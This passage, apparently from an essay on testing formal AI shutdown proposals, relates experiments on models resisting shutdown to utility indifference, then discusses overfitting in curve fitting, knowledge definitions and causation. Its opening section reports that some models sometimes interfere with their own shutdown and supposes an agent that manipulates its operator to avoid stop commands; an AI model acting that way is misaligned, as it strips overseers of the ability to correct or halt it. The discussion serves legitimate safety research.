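### What the experiments say about formal proposals

None of these models implements utility indifference, Nayebi's five ranked terms or any of the other formulas. Nobody can locate a normal utility function in GPT-5, or check whether it receives the right compensation after the shutdown button is pressed. GPT-5's perfect score and Grok 4's poor one are therefore not evidence for or against Armstrong's formula.

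The results are still relevant to the reasons for having such a formula. They show that a model with an ordinary task will sometimes interfere with its own shutdown, which was only a prediction in 2015. They also suggest that the simple picture of an agent with a fixed goal describes current systems poorly. Adding a sentence about priorities almost completely changed what o3 and Gemini did, though it wouldn't change a fixed utility function.

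The tests cover only part of what Soares and colleagues required. *ShutdownMod* tests whether an agent stops when told to, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never telling it to stop would get a perfect score. The mathematics test does give models a chance to interfere. Neither tests whether an agent would provoke a shutdown or build machinery that obeys shutdown commands, the cases where utility indifference failed. Both also give models their goals in the instructions, whereas Thornley's proposal is for agents that acquired bad goals in training.

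To test a proposal this way, researchers first have to put it into a model. Hudson did this with a written description, and Cullen and colleagues did it by training models to choose at random between run lengths. Researchers could then compare the model's behaviour before and after on tasks that weren't used in training. But the test has to match the behaviour the proposal is meant to produce. Thornley's neutral agent won't give anything up to avoid an early shutdown, and in the recorded tasks an agent could usually ignore the request without harming its work. A closer test would require the agent to give something up in order to resist, and see whether it still did.

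## Curve fitting: why a perfect fit can predict badly

Researchers test models on tasks that weren't used in training because good results on the training data can be misleading. The same problem arises when statisticians fit a curve to points on a graph. A curve gives a value of y for each value of x, much as a formal proposal gives a behaviour for each situation. A measurement of y is like a verdict about a situation, and either can be wrong. In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers makes a similar comparison for ethics, in which a model takes the facts of a case and predicts what is right.

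### Six measurements and two curves

Suppose y is really equal to x, but the instrument that measures y makes small random errors, which statisticians call noise.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured y | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Error | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Someone who doesn't know the true relation might fit a straight line. The line with the smallest sum of squared misses is roughly y = 0.12 + 0.97x. It misses every point, but never by more than 0.3. A fifth-degree polynomial has six adjustable coefficients, so it can be made to pass exactly through all six points. The philosopher Timothy Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, notes that for any n points there is a polynomial of degree n − 1 that passes through all of them.

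At x = 6 the true value is 6. The line predicts about 5.9 and the polynomial predicts −6.1. Writing y₀ for the measurement at x = 0, and so on, the polynomial's prediction is

6y₅ − 15y₄ + 20y₃ − 15y₂ + 6y₁ − y₀

With perfect measurements, the polynomial's prediction would be exactly 6. But the formula multiplies the measurement errors by up to 20, and here they all push the prediction down, by a total of 12.1. This set of errors is unlucky. With typical errors of 0.2, the polynomial would usually be wrong by about 6 at this point, and the line by about 0.2.

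Now suppose someone measures y at x = 6 and gets 6.1. A sixth-degree polynomial fits all seven points exactly. The old polynomial predicted −55.1 at x = 7, and the new one predicts 30.3. The line's prediction moves only from 6.9 to 7.0. Williamson describes the same pattern, in which refitting after each new measurement produces increasingly wild curves instead of gradually approaching the truth.

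The fifth-degree polynomial does much better between the old points than outside their range. At x = 2.5, for example, it gives 2.6. A rule can therefore pass new cases that resemble the old ones and still fail badly on cases that don't.

### The price of a parameter

An adjustable parameter is a number that someone chooses to make a curve fit the data. Adding one never makes the best fit worse, so closeness of fit alone always favours the more complicated curve. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to correct for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives his criterion as

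score = log Pr(Data | L(M)) − k

Here M is a family of curves, such as all straight lines. L(M) is the curve in M that fits the data best, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term increases as the fit improves, and the second subtracts one for each parameter.

If the noise follows a normal distribution with a known variance, σ², each parameter reduces the sum of squared misses by σ² on average, just by following the noise. If someone then repeats the measurements at the same values of x, the noise will be different, and each parameter will add σ² to the sum on average. The curve therefore fits the old data better than the new data by an average of 2σ² per parameter, which corresponds to a deduction of one point per parameter on the logarithmic scale.

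The next table gives scores for σ = 0.2, leaving out a constant that is the same for every curve.

| Curve | Parameters | Sum of squared misses | Akaike's score | Prediction at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 16.55 | −207.9 | 2.5 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0.23 | −4.9 | 5.9 |
| Second degree | 3 | 0.23 | −5.8 | 5.8 |
| Third degree | 4 | 0.17 | −6.1 | 5.0 |
| Fourth degree | 5 | 0.16 | −7.0 | 5.6 |
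| Fifth degree | 6 | 0 | −6.0 | −6.1 |

The straight line has the best score. Even so, it fits the noise a little, since the true relation, y = x, has a slightly larger sum of squared misses (0.26). The fifth-degree curve scores only about one point worse than the line because the score estimates accuracy on measurements like the old ones and is a poor guide to accuracy at x = 6.

The result also depends on how accurate the instrument is. Someone who believed that σ was 0.1 would give the line a score of −13.6 and the fifth-degree polynomial still −6.0, so the polynomial would win. Applying this reasoning to a patched proposal therefore requires some idea of how often the verdicts are wrong.

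In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Akaike's result to explain why scientists prefer simple theories. A theory with few adjustable parameters can't fit much of the noise, so if it fits the data well, it probably captures a real pattern. This is a reason to value simplicity even in a complicated world, but the simplest theory isn't always best, as the constant's very poor score shows.

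Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, doubts that simplicity is a universal guide and thinks appeals to it stand in for facts about the subject. The example gives this view some support, because the line predicts well at x = 6 only if the true relation is still straight there. If y levelled off after x = 5, the line would be wrong, and Akaike's score wouldn't show it.

### Flexibility that a count can miss

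Williamson warns that the number of parameters is only a rough guide to a theory's flexibility. A sine wave has three parameters (height, frequency and starting point), while a cubic curve has four. But a sine wave with a high enough frequency can fit all sorts of data that show no sign of a wave, and scientists would think it bizarre to prefer the sine wave to a cubic that fits equally well.

Several parameters can also be hidden in one. For instance, alternating the digits of 0.27 and 0.45 gives 0.2475, from which anyone can recover both numbers. Williamson points out that a single real number can encode any finite list of real numbers this way, so a model with many parameters can be rewritten as a model with one.

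The same thing can happen with a rule in words. "Never do anything on the prohibited list" is a short rule, but the list can be as long as its author likes. A better measure than length is how many different sets of verdicts the rule could have matched. With ten test cases, each judged either "allowed" or "forbidden", there are 1,024 possible sets of verdicts, and a list of prohibitions can be written to match any of them. A rule that forbids any action whose impact is above some threshold can match at most 11, because the designer can only choose where to put the cut-off once the cases are in order of impact.

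If one of the ten verdicts is mistaken, the threshold rule will probably conflict with it, which gives the designer a reason to recheck that verdict, while the list will include the mistake without any conflict to reveal it.

### When prediction deserves more credit

Accommodation means fitting a theory to results that are already known. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, ask when a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for accommodating it. They imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data. Penny proposes her theory after seeing some of the data and then predicts the rest accurately, while Annie sees all the data before proposing hers.

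Suppose Penny has seen the first four of the six measurements above. If she fits a straight line, she predicts about 4.0 and 4.9 for the last two, close to the measured 4.2 and 4.8. If she passes a cubic exactly through her four points, she predicts 0.8 and −5.8. So if her predictions are accurate, that is evidence that she didn't overfit. Annie's theory will match the last two measurements whether she chose the line or the fifth-degree polynomial, so we can't tell from a good match which she chose.

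This matters only if we don't know what the theories are or how the scientists arrived at them. If Penny and Annie propose the same line, it is equally good whoever proposes it. If they propose different curves whose Akaike scores we can calculate, we should compare the scores and ignore how they arrived at the curves. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it doesn't protect against overfitting, and they don't say how often real science includes that protection.

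Other philosophers have denied that timing matters at all. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes argued that people usually have some independent reason for a hypothesis they propose in advance, and that this reason makes it more credible. If the hypothesis was just a guess, he thought, proposing it first adds nothing to its credibility.

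Colin Howson gave an example in which accommodation works well. Someone draws tickets from an urn many times, putting each one back, and finds that 60% of the draws are black. They propose that about 60% of the tickets in the urn are black. Although they built this hypothesis from the data, the data support it strongly because we already have good reason to think the draws were random.

In Patrick Maher's example favouring prediction, one person correctly predicts 99 coin tosses with no obvious pattern and says the next will be heads. Another watches the same 99 tosses and then also says the next will be heads. Most people would trust the first person more, and Maher thinks this is because that person probably has a reliable method. In Marc Lange's version, the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, so anybody can see the pattern and there is little reason to trust the first person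 more. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* argues that even on Maher's own account, whether the theory or the evidence came first has no scientific importance.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since many who reject timing as evidence accept that it can indicate how much freedom a designer had. This is useful when we can't judge that freedom directly. Someone reading a finished proposal can see its terms but usually not the versions the designer tried and discarded.

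John Worrall gives a more specific reason for caution about results used to build a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with the wave theory of light, which doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. Scientists can calculate the wavelength from the pattern of bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. The bands then support that wavelength, but only if there is other evidence that light is a wave. Similarly, if a designer sets the weight on an impact penalty so that a robot avoids a vase, the vase case may support that weight, but not the idea of penalising impact.

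A result can also follow from a theory's central idea without any adjustment. Planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. We should expect this if the Earth orbits the Sun and sometimes passes another planet, as Copernicus proposed. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre and had to add extra circles to the planets' paths to get the same result. Worrall therefore thinks the backward motion is better evidence for Copernicus's theory than for Ptolemy's, although both sides already knew about it.

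### Patches that predict and patches that only rescue

Scientists often patch theories too. When a planet strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, they could keep the theory and suppose that another, unseen planet was pulling on the first. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier did this and correctly predicted the position of Neptune. The same kind of patch failed for Mercury because there was no such planet. Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit.

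Lakatos (1968) proposed in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that good patches can be told from bad ones by judging a series of theories together. A series is progressive if each new version rules out something the previous one allowed and some of these new predictions turn out to be true. Otherwise it is degenerating. The patch that added an unseen planet could have failed, because the planet might not have been in the predicted place, whereas the patch "all bodies are Newtonian except for seventeen anomalous ones" makes no new prediction to test.

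Lakatos thought scientists could tolerate such exceptions as long as they treated them as unsolved problems and each new theory explained at least some of the earlier exceptions. By this standard, a patch to a safety proposal is progressive if it also changes what the agent would do in some case the designer wasn't trying to fix, and the new behaviour there is right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes a mathematical example from his earlier work. For a cube, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and mathematicians once conjectured that the answer was 2 for every solid with flat faces. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside is a counterexample, because it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Restricting the conjecture to solids for which the answer is 2 would make it true by definition, and therefore uninformative.

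A more reasonable patch excludes solids with holes or tunnels, but it is too broad, because a cube with a square hole drilled through it still gives 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. Lakatos thought this pointed to a deeper problem, that of finding a relationship that holds for all such solids.

The standard can also give the wrong answer if applied too early. Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, argued in 1974 that attempts to explain IQ differences between groups by their environments were a degenerating programme. In 1987, James Flynn reported large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity couldn't explain. Lakatos's theory allows for such recoveries, so a run of bad patches is a reason to doubt an idea but doesn't prove it hopeless.

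### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo asks whether a hypothesis that passed a test would probably have failed it if the hypothesis were false. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) says a hypothesis hasn't passed a severe test if people kept it after doing little or nothing that could have refuted it. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* gives Mayo and Spanos's two-part definition of a severe test. The result has to agree with the hypothesis, and if the hypothesis were false, the test would very probably have given a result that agreed with it less well.

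For example, suppose designers test a proposal on ten fresh cases, drawn at random from the situations an agent will face and not used to design or patch the proposal. A proposal that goes wrong in 30% of situations would pass all ten only about 3% of the time, so ten passes are strong evidence that the failure rate is below 30%. But a proposal that goes wrong in 1% of situations would pass all ten about 90% of the time, so the same result is weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The designers would need about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing such a proposal fail at least once.

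If the designers had kept patching the proposal until it passed the ten cases, it would have passed them no matter how often it failed on other cases. But a single well-chosen case can be a severe test of the narrower claim that the proposal lacks one known flaw. Mayo (2004) counts a result as good evidence that a particular error is absent if the test would very probably have detected the error had it been present.

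Severity doesn't always require new data. If a teacher averages a class's test scores and says the average is 1,100, the scores are excellent evidence for this claim, even though the teacher derived it from them. The teacher's claim would have fit any scores, but it couldn't have fit them if it were false. The same reasoning can justify a patch. During the eclipse of 1919, two sets of photographs supported Einstein's prediction about how much the Sun bends starlight, and a third disagreed. Astronomers discarded the third because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo thinks they were right because the evidence of damage was good, though another philosopher has questioned its strength.

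### How a test set wears out

A test that looks severe can be easy to pass if many attempts are made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many kinds of infant training, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. The study found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some would probably have appeared by chance. With 100 independent comparisons, no real effects, and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, there would be five false alarms on average and about a 99% chance of at least one.

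Designers have the same problem if they keep checking new versions of a rule against one test set, a collection of cases that they don't use to build the rule. With repeated use, the test set can quickly become less reliable. Adaptive data analysis studies what happens when people choose each new question after seeing the answers to earlier ones.

Suppose a test set has 100 yes-or-no cases with hidden answers. A designer who knows nothing about the cases can submit a full set of guesses and learn how many are right, but not which ones. The designer submits 101 sets of random guesses and reverses every answer in the sets that score below 50, which are nearly half of them. The 101 sets now average about 54. For each case, the designer then takes the answer that most of the sets give. This combined set scores about 79 on the test but would still score about 50 on 100 new cases.

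Each total score revealed a little about the hidden answers, and the vote combined that information. Submitting the best of the 101 random sets would have scored only about 62. The designer did much better by using the earlier scores to build something new. Someone who patches a rule after each failure is also using earlier results in this way.

One remedy is to use the test set only once, at the end. Another is to reveal less each time. If the designer in the example learned a score only when it was below 35 or above 65, the designer would usually learn none of the 101 scores. Revealing less is harder with imagined cases, because a designer who reads a counterexample learns the whole situation and the verdict at once, and the case is then no longer fresh for that designer.

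## Defining knowledge: when the verdicts on cases contain errors

Statisticians expect some of their measurements to be wrong, but philosophers have often placed more trust in their verdicts on imagined cases. Their attempts to define knowledge show the problems this can cause. The traditional definition of knowledge is justified true belief. By this definition, you know that it is raining if it is raining, you believe that it is, and you have good reason to believe it.

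In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The head of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But the company will hire Smith, who happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, yet most philosophers judge that he doesn't know it, because he is right only by luck. Skillful Reasoning quotes a simpler case that Bertrand Russell described in 1948, in which someone looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time.

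### Sixty years of patches

One early fix required that the belief not rest on anything false. Smith's belief rests on the false claim that Jones will get the job, so it no longer counts as knowledge. But this definition is too strict. Suppose a speaker counts 53 people in a room of 52, having counted one person twice, and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. The speaker surely still knows there are enough handouts.

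In 1967 Alvin Goldman proposed instead that the fact must cause the belief. The coins in Smith's pocket had no part in causing his belief, so again he doesn't know. Goldman later published a case that challenges this definition too. Henry is driving through a district where, unknown to him, people have put up fake barns that look real from the road. He happens to look at the only real one and believes it is a barn. The barn caused his belief, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because any of the fakes would have fooled him. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* notes that intuitions about this case are divided.

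Robert Nozick's 1981 definition of knowledge required that you wouldn't believe something if it were false. This rules out knowledge in the cases of Smith and the stopped clock, and in Henry's case if a fake would otherwise have stood in the real barn's place. Nozick saw that it also implies that a grandmother doesn't know her visiting grandson is well, if her family would have hidden an illness from her. He therefore considered only situations in which she forms the belief in the same way, here by looking at him. Saul Kripke then supposed that nobody can make a red fake, and that Henry is looking at a real red barn. Without that barn, Henry might have believed that a white fake was a barn, but he wouldn't have believed that he was seeing a red one. By Nozick's definition, Henry knows that there is a red barn in front of him but doesn't know that there is a barn.

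Williamson uses this history as an example in his 2024 book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*. As he describes it, philosophers add an "or" when a definition is too strict and an "and" when it is too loose, and a change that fixes one case often breaks another. The definitions grew so complicated that ordinary speakers could hardly understand them, although they were supposed to describe a concept those speakers use with ease. Williamson takes the steady growth in complexity and the repeated failures on new cases as signs of overfitting.

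### When one verdict can refute a theory

The philosophers Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg call a method "error-fragile" if a single mistake can do great damage. Williamson applies the term to philosophers who abandon a theory as soon as it conflicts with an accepted verdict. If they never reconsider the theories they abandon, one wrong verdict is enough to make them lose a true theory.

Suppose there are twenty verdicts, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that exactly one is wrong is slightly higher, at about 38%. Philosophers who insisted on matching every verdict would therefore reject the true theory about 64% of the time.

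In *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, Weinberg (2016) does a similar calculation for a device that tests whether chemicals are acids. A device that is right 95% of the time can still be too unreliable to choose between theories that differ over only one or two samples. One that is right only 51% of the time might do better if its errors were independent each time it tested the same sample, since the majority of about 6,800 readings would then be right 95% of the time and more readings would raise that further. But someone who thinks about Smith's coins again will probably reach the same verdict, so repeating the judgment helps much less.

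Williamson explains such repeated errors by saying that people rely on heuristics, quick rules of thumb that work most of the time. *Heuristics* (Williamson, 2023) gives the example of the rule that small changes don't matter. If we hear that Mary was in London and took a step forward, we assume that she is still in London, because almost every step that starts in London also ends there. But if we apply the rule to every step of a walk to Brighton, we conclude that she never leaves London. Similarly, if losing one hair never makes anyone bald, nobody can go bald one hair at a time. Each verdict seems right, but they can't all be true, so no theory can fit them all.

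Errors like these aren't independent. Asking more people won't reveal a mistake that everyone makes, and thinking harder may just mean applying the same rule more carefully. If all twenty verdicts came from one heuristic and were right or wrong together, the chance that they were all right would be 95%. But if they were wrong, they would still be consistent with one another, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

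Mizrahi points out in *Don't Believe the Hype* that when a theory conflicts with a verdict on a case, either the theory is false or our judgements about such cases are not a good guide to the truth. Copernicus's opponents argued that if the Earth moved, the stars should seem to shift during the year, but nobody could see this. They had assumed that the stars were fairly close. The stars do shift, but they are so far away that astronomers needed good telescopes to detect it.

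### Could the simple definition be right after all?

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, suggests that philosophers might have done better to keep defining knowledge as justified true belief and reject the verdict that Gettier's cases aren't knowledge. People once called whales fish, and we think they were mistaken about whales rather than using "fish" with a different meaning. Weatherson concludes that what a word means depends partly on how people use it and partly on which properties are simple and important enough to be worth naming. Justified true belief fits our use of "know" badly in Gettier cases, but it combines three simple ideas. Rival definitions may fit only a little better and are far more complicated.

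Weatherson thinks a theory that conflicted with nearly all our verdicts would be false. He counts each conflict against a theory, though less so if we can explain why our verdict is wrong. For example, Gilbert Ryle thought that scratching your head was neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice explained that calling it voluntary only sounds odd because we usually ask whether an action was voluntary when someone may have done something wrong. We can therefore keep the simple theory that head-scratching is voluntary. Weatherson also notes that philosophers are inconsistent, since they usually treat Gettier cases as refuting the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, but rarely treat a single unwelcome result as refuting utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that does the most good.

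Williamson takes this defence seriously but rejects it. He says that to make it convincing, someone would have to identify the faulty heuristic, find independent evidence that we use it, and show that it produces the verdict on Gettier cases. They would also have to explain why "know" refers to justified true belief and not to something closer to what the heuristic picks out. He knows of no promising attempt to do any of this.

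He also argues that the definition is less simple than it looks. Suppose Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, but Jones doesn't own one. Brown is in Barcelona, though Smith has no idea where he is. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. This belief is justified because of its first half and true because of its second half, so Smith knows it by the original definition. Any justified belief can be joined to any unrelated truth in this way to make "knowledge". Williamson uses simple formal models to show that the things a person knows by this definition are exactly these combinations. The models assume that a justified belief in one half of an "either–or" statement gives you a justified belief in the whole, which may be unrealistic. But the result doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about Smith, so it gives a separate reason to doubt the definition.

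Another of his reasons is that we often explain what animals and small children do by what they know, though asking whether their beliefs are justified seems out of place. Williamson suspects that knowledge has no definition of the kind philosophers were looking for. If so, overfitting wasted a lot of their effort but didn't make them reject a correct definition.

### What people say about Gettier cases

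Whether to keep a simple theory depends partly on how often verdicts are wrong, and experiments give some idea of this. In 2001 Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave American students a story about Bob, who believes his friend Jill drives an American car because she has owned a Buick for years. Someone has stolen the Buick, and Jill has replaced it with another American car. Among students with a Western background, 26% said Bob really knew, compared with 57% of those with an East Asian background and 61% of those with a South Asian background.

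The last two groups had only 23 students each, so the evidence that the verdict depended on culture was weaker than it looked. Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, accepts that later studies did not reproduce the difference. When Edouard Machery and colleagues tested two Gettier cases in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, well under half of the participants in every country said the character had knowledge.

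Other details still affect people's verdicts. Machery's group found that people were less inclined to deny knowledge in a Gettier case if they had just read about a justified false belief. They were also less inclined to deny it in a stopped-clock story than in a similar story where the belief came from what someone had said. In a memory test, participants read about a detective who "thought" a suspect was guilty and was right by luck. Nearly half later remembered reading that he "knew". Other studies found that people were more willing to attribute knowledge of an action's side effects if the effects were bad, a factor few philosophers would want to include in a definition.

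Evidence is mixed on whether expertise changes people's verdicts. Williamson cites research suggesting that professional philosophers' verdicts mostly match other people's when experimenters check that participants understood the story. In 2020 the psychologists Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman compared 204 philosophers with 336 members of the public and 1,581 academics from other fields. But in their study, the public and the other academics attributed knowledge in some Gettier cases where the philosophers did not.

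The fake-barn case shows the risk of overfitting most clearly. Philosophers used it to argue against several definitions of knowledge, and they added conditions so that Henry would not count as knowing that he is looking at a barn. But Weinberg reports very little evidence that people generally deny that Henry knows this. If he does know, those conditions were added to fit a mistaken verdict.

Weinberg sums up his advice as "more noise means simpler curves". He accepts that most people deny knowledge in most Gettier cases, so he doesn't claim that justified true belief is the right definition. He thinks it might still be, because the verdicts are unusually sensitive to irrelevant details and the cases are rare and strange. But he doubts that we can use Weatherson's standard to decide, since it is hard to tell whether justified true belief is a more natural property than, say, true belief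 produced by a reliable process.

### Williamson's critics

Greco (2025), in *Timothy Williamson, Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, calls Williamson a "paradigmatic bullet biter", someone who accepts strange conclusions for the sake of a simple theory. Williamson accepts, for example, that a single hair marks the boundary between being bald and not being bald. In a related post, *Biting Bullets*, Greco says this approach is attractive because a theory flexible enough to fit any verdict doesn't explain any of them. A reader replied that a rigid theory is just as useless if it has a precise boundary that nobody can ever locate.

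A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Williamson "the bullet-biter"* made a more direct objection in October 2025. We normally recognise that someone has misused a word because their use differs from that of competent speakers. If competent speakers consistently say the same thing, the commenter argued, a theory of meaning should explain what they say, not dismiss it as a mistake. Williamson's example of Mary's walk shows that widely shared verdicts can be wrong, because the verdicts in that example together imply something false. But the verdicts on Gettier cases conflict only with the definition under test, so there is less reason to suspect them. This supports Williamson's own demand for independent evidence before anyone blames a heuristic.

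Another commenter thought that Williamson had changed his position. In earlier work he argued that our evidence consists of what we know, and therefore contains nothing false. He now bases his argument on "data", which can be false, and the commenter doubted that scientists distinguish data from evidence in this way. As long as some verdicts are wrong, the worry about overfitting seems to apply whichever word he uses.

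Kit Fine's 2026 criticism concerns what counts as extra flexibility. In Fine's theory of meaning, one set of facts makes a sentence true and another makes it false, whereas in standard logic a sentence is false whenever it isn't true. Williamson sees the second set as an extra adjustable part. Fine suggests that a version of the theory based on a fixed relation between facts adds no flexibility, just as the speed of light is a constant that physicists can't adjust. Williamson replies in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* that a constant still gives theorists room to adjust their theories if nobody knows its value.

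Greco also mentions that modern AI models have enormous numbers of parameters and don't seem to suffer from overfitting. He reports Williamson's answer that philosophers usually want to understand something, not just predict it. That answer is less helpful to someone testing a safety proposal, who needs to predict what an agent will do.

### Moral verdicts as noisy data

Many verdicts on alignment cases are moral, and there is reason to think moral verdicts are less reliable. The philosopher Nicholas Beckstead points to past moral errors, experiments on bias, and proofs that some of our strongest moral intuitions contradict one another. He recommends treating intuitions as noisy data, which means starting with a probability for each moral theory, based partly on how simple it is, and then adjusting it according to how reliable the intuitions are.

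Suppose you think a simple theory has a 90% chance of being right, but it conflicts with an intuition that fits its only rival. If intuitions of this kind are right 95% of the time, the theory's probability falls to about 32%. If they are right only 70% of the time, it falls to about 79%. Ten more intuitions produced by the same bias should hardly change these figures. A weakness of this method is that a high starting probability also makes a false theory harder to reject. People who distrust intuitions about cases still need some reason to trust their judgement about which theories are likely.

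Powers uses Kant to show how a mistaken moral verdict can spread. Kant held that we should never treat a person merely as a means, a principle that doesn't distinguish between men and women. But like most people around him, he also believed that husbands were superior to their wives. Powers imagines adding a clause about husbands' superiority to make the theory fit this belief. The new theory would match the accepted verdict on marriage, but it would also approve of unequal incomes and unequal roles in public life. Powers doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way. We can see the error only because we no longer share it, and future readers will probably find similar errors in our own verdicts.

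Powers doubts that testing a finished model on held-back data would work well in ethics. It isn't clear how to choose which cases to hold back, or whether there are enough good ones to spare. It can also be hard to tell whether the model has failed. A weather forecaster who predicts clouds can check the sky, but when a theory tells us to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, we may not know whether it is right, and holding the case back doesn't make our verdict on it more accurate.

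Powers suggests being more selective about which cases to fit. The best ones come from a simple rule, such as "harm one person to save several", and call for the same kind of judgement. In a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, a tractor also threatens the five, and the trolley would stop the tractor by hitting the one person on the side track. Powers thinks that a theory about harming one to save several may not need to change if it gives a bad result there, although some odd cases could matter for other reasons. This advice seems reasonable for a theory that guides people's own decisions, but it is riskier for a rule that an AI system will follow, because a system that searches for high scores may bring about the odd case itself.

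## Defining causation: when there are too many cases to survey

A boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker. She sees it coming, ducks, and walks home unhurt. Clarke reports in *Why Your Causal Intuitions are Corrupt* that people typically think the boulder's fall didn't cause her to walk home.

Actual causation concerns whether one particular event caused another. "David's smoking caused his cancer" is a claim about actual causation, unlike the general claim "smoking causes lung cancer." Courts have to settle such questions to decide who is liable for a loss. Researchers have tried to define actual causation much as they have tried to define knowledge, by patching definitions to fit short stories. But these stories translate into equations, so we can count how many there could be.

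### The boulder in equations

A causal model consists of variables and equations that show how each variable depends on the others. For the boulder, let B be 1 if it falls, D be 1 if the hiker ducks, and H be 1 if she walks home. Each is 0 otherwise. She ducks only if the boulder falls, and she gets home unless it falls and she doesn't duck:

D = B

H = 1 − B × (1 − D)

To find what would have happened without the boulder, we set B to 0 and recalculate. D becomes 0 and H stays 1. To find what would have happened if she hadn't ducked, we replace the equation for D with D = 0 and leave B at 1, because ducking can't change whether the boulder fell. H then becomes 0.

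Lawyers use a "but-for" test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome wouldn't have happened without it. By this test, ducking caused the hiker to get home and the boulder didn't, as most people would expect. But the test fails in another standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the test even though it clearly caused the bottle to shatter.

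In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that an event is also a cause if a chain of but-for causes links it to the outcome. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, explains that this definition works when Billy would have thrown only if Suzy hadn't, but not when they both throw. The definition also gives the wrong answer about the boulder. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking got her home, so the definition counts the boulder as a cause of her getting home.

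### Three definitions and a loaded gun

In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed applying the but-for test while holding some other facts fixed. For example, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and suppose that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

Their definition also let them change other facts, for instance by supposing that Billy never threw. To limit this freedom, they required the outcome to still happen when the suspected cause was present and the other facts were changed, even if any of the remaining variables went back to their actual values.

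Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample in 2003. In it, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot. C loads and fires his own, and the prisoner dies. A's loading B's gun clearly didn't cause the death.

| Situation | A loads B's gun | B shoots | C shoots | Prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | Yes | Dies |
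| Change B and C | Yes | Yes | No | Dies |
| Change A as well | No | Yes | No | Lives |
| Change only C | Yes | No | No | Lives |

The 2001 definition lets us change what B and C do, then check whether the outcome depends on A. With those changes, the prisoner dies only if A loads the gun, so A's action counts as a cause. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 revision also requires that, when A loads the gun, the prisoner still dies if we make only some of the changes. If we change only what C does, the prisoner lives, so A's action no longer counts.

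Under the 2001 definition, a cause can always be a single event, and other researchers had relied on this to work out how hard it is to compute causes. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that this isn't always true under the patched 2005 definition.

There were more counterexamples. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has changed their mind and never adds the poison. Under both definitions, the antidote caused the person to survive, because the person would have died without it if the assassin had added the poison. One response was to rule out comparisons with situations less normal than the actual one.

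Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, took away most of the freedom to change other facts. By this definition, an event or a combination of events is a cause of an outcome if:

1. both the cause and the outcome happened;
2. for some set of other variables held at their actual values, changing the cause would have prevented the outcome;
3. no smaller part of the cause meets these conditions.

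This definition is simpler and passes the gun case directly, since C actually shot and the prisoner would have died whatever A did. The antidote alone is no longer a cause, though the antidote and the absence of poison together are. Less intuitively, if lightning and a dropped match would each have started a forest fire, the two together are the cause and neither is a cause by itself.

All three definitions still fail if the assassin adds the poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the definitions count the antidote as a cause of survival, even though it only removed a danger that it had created.

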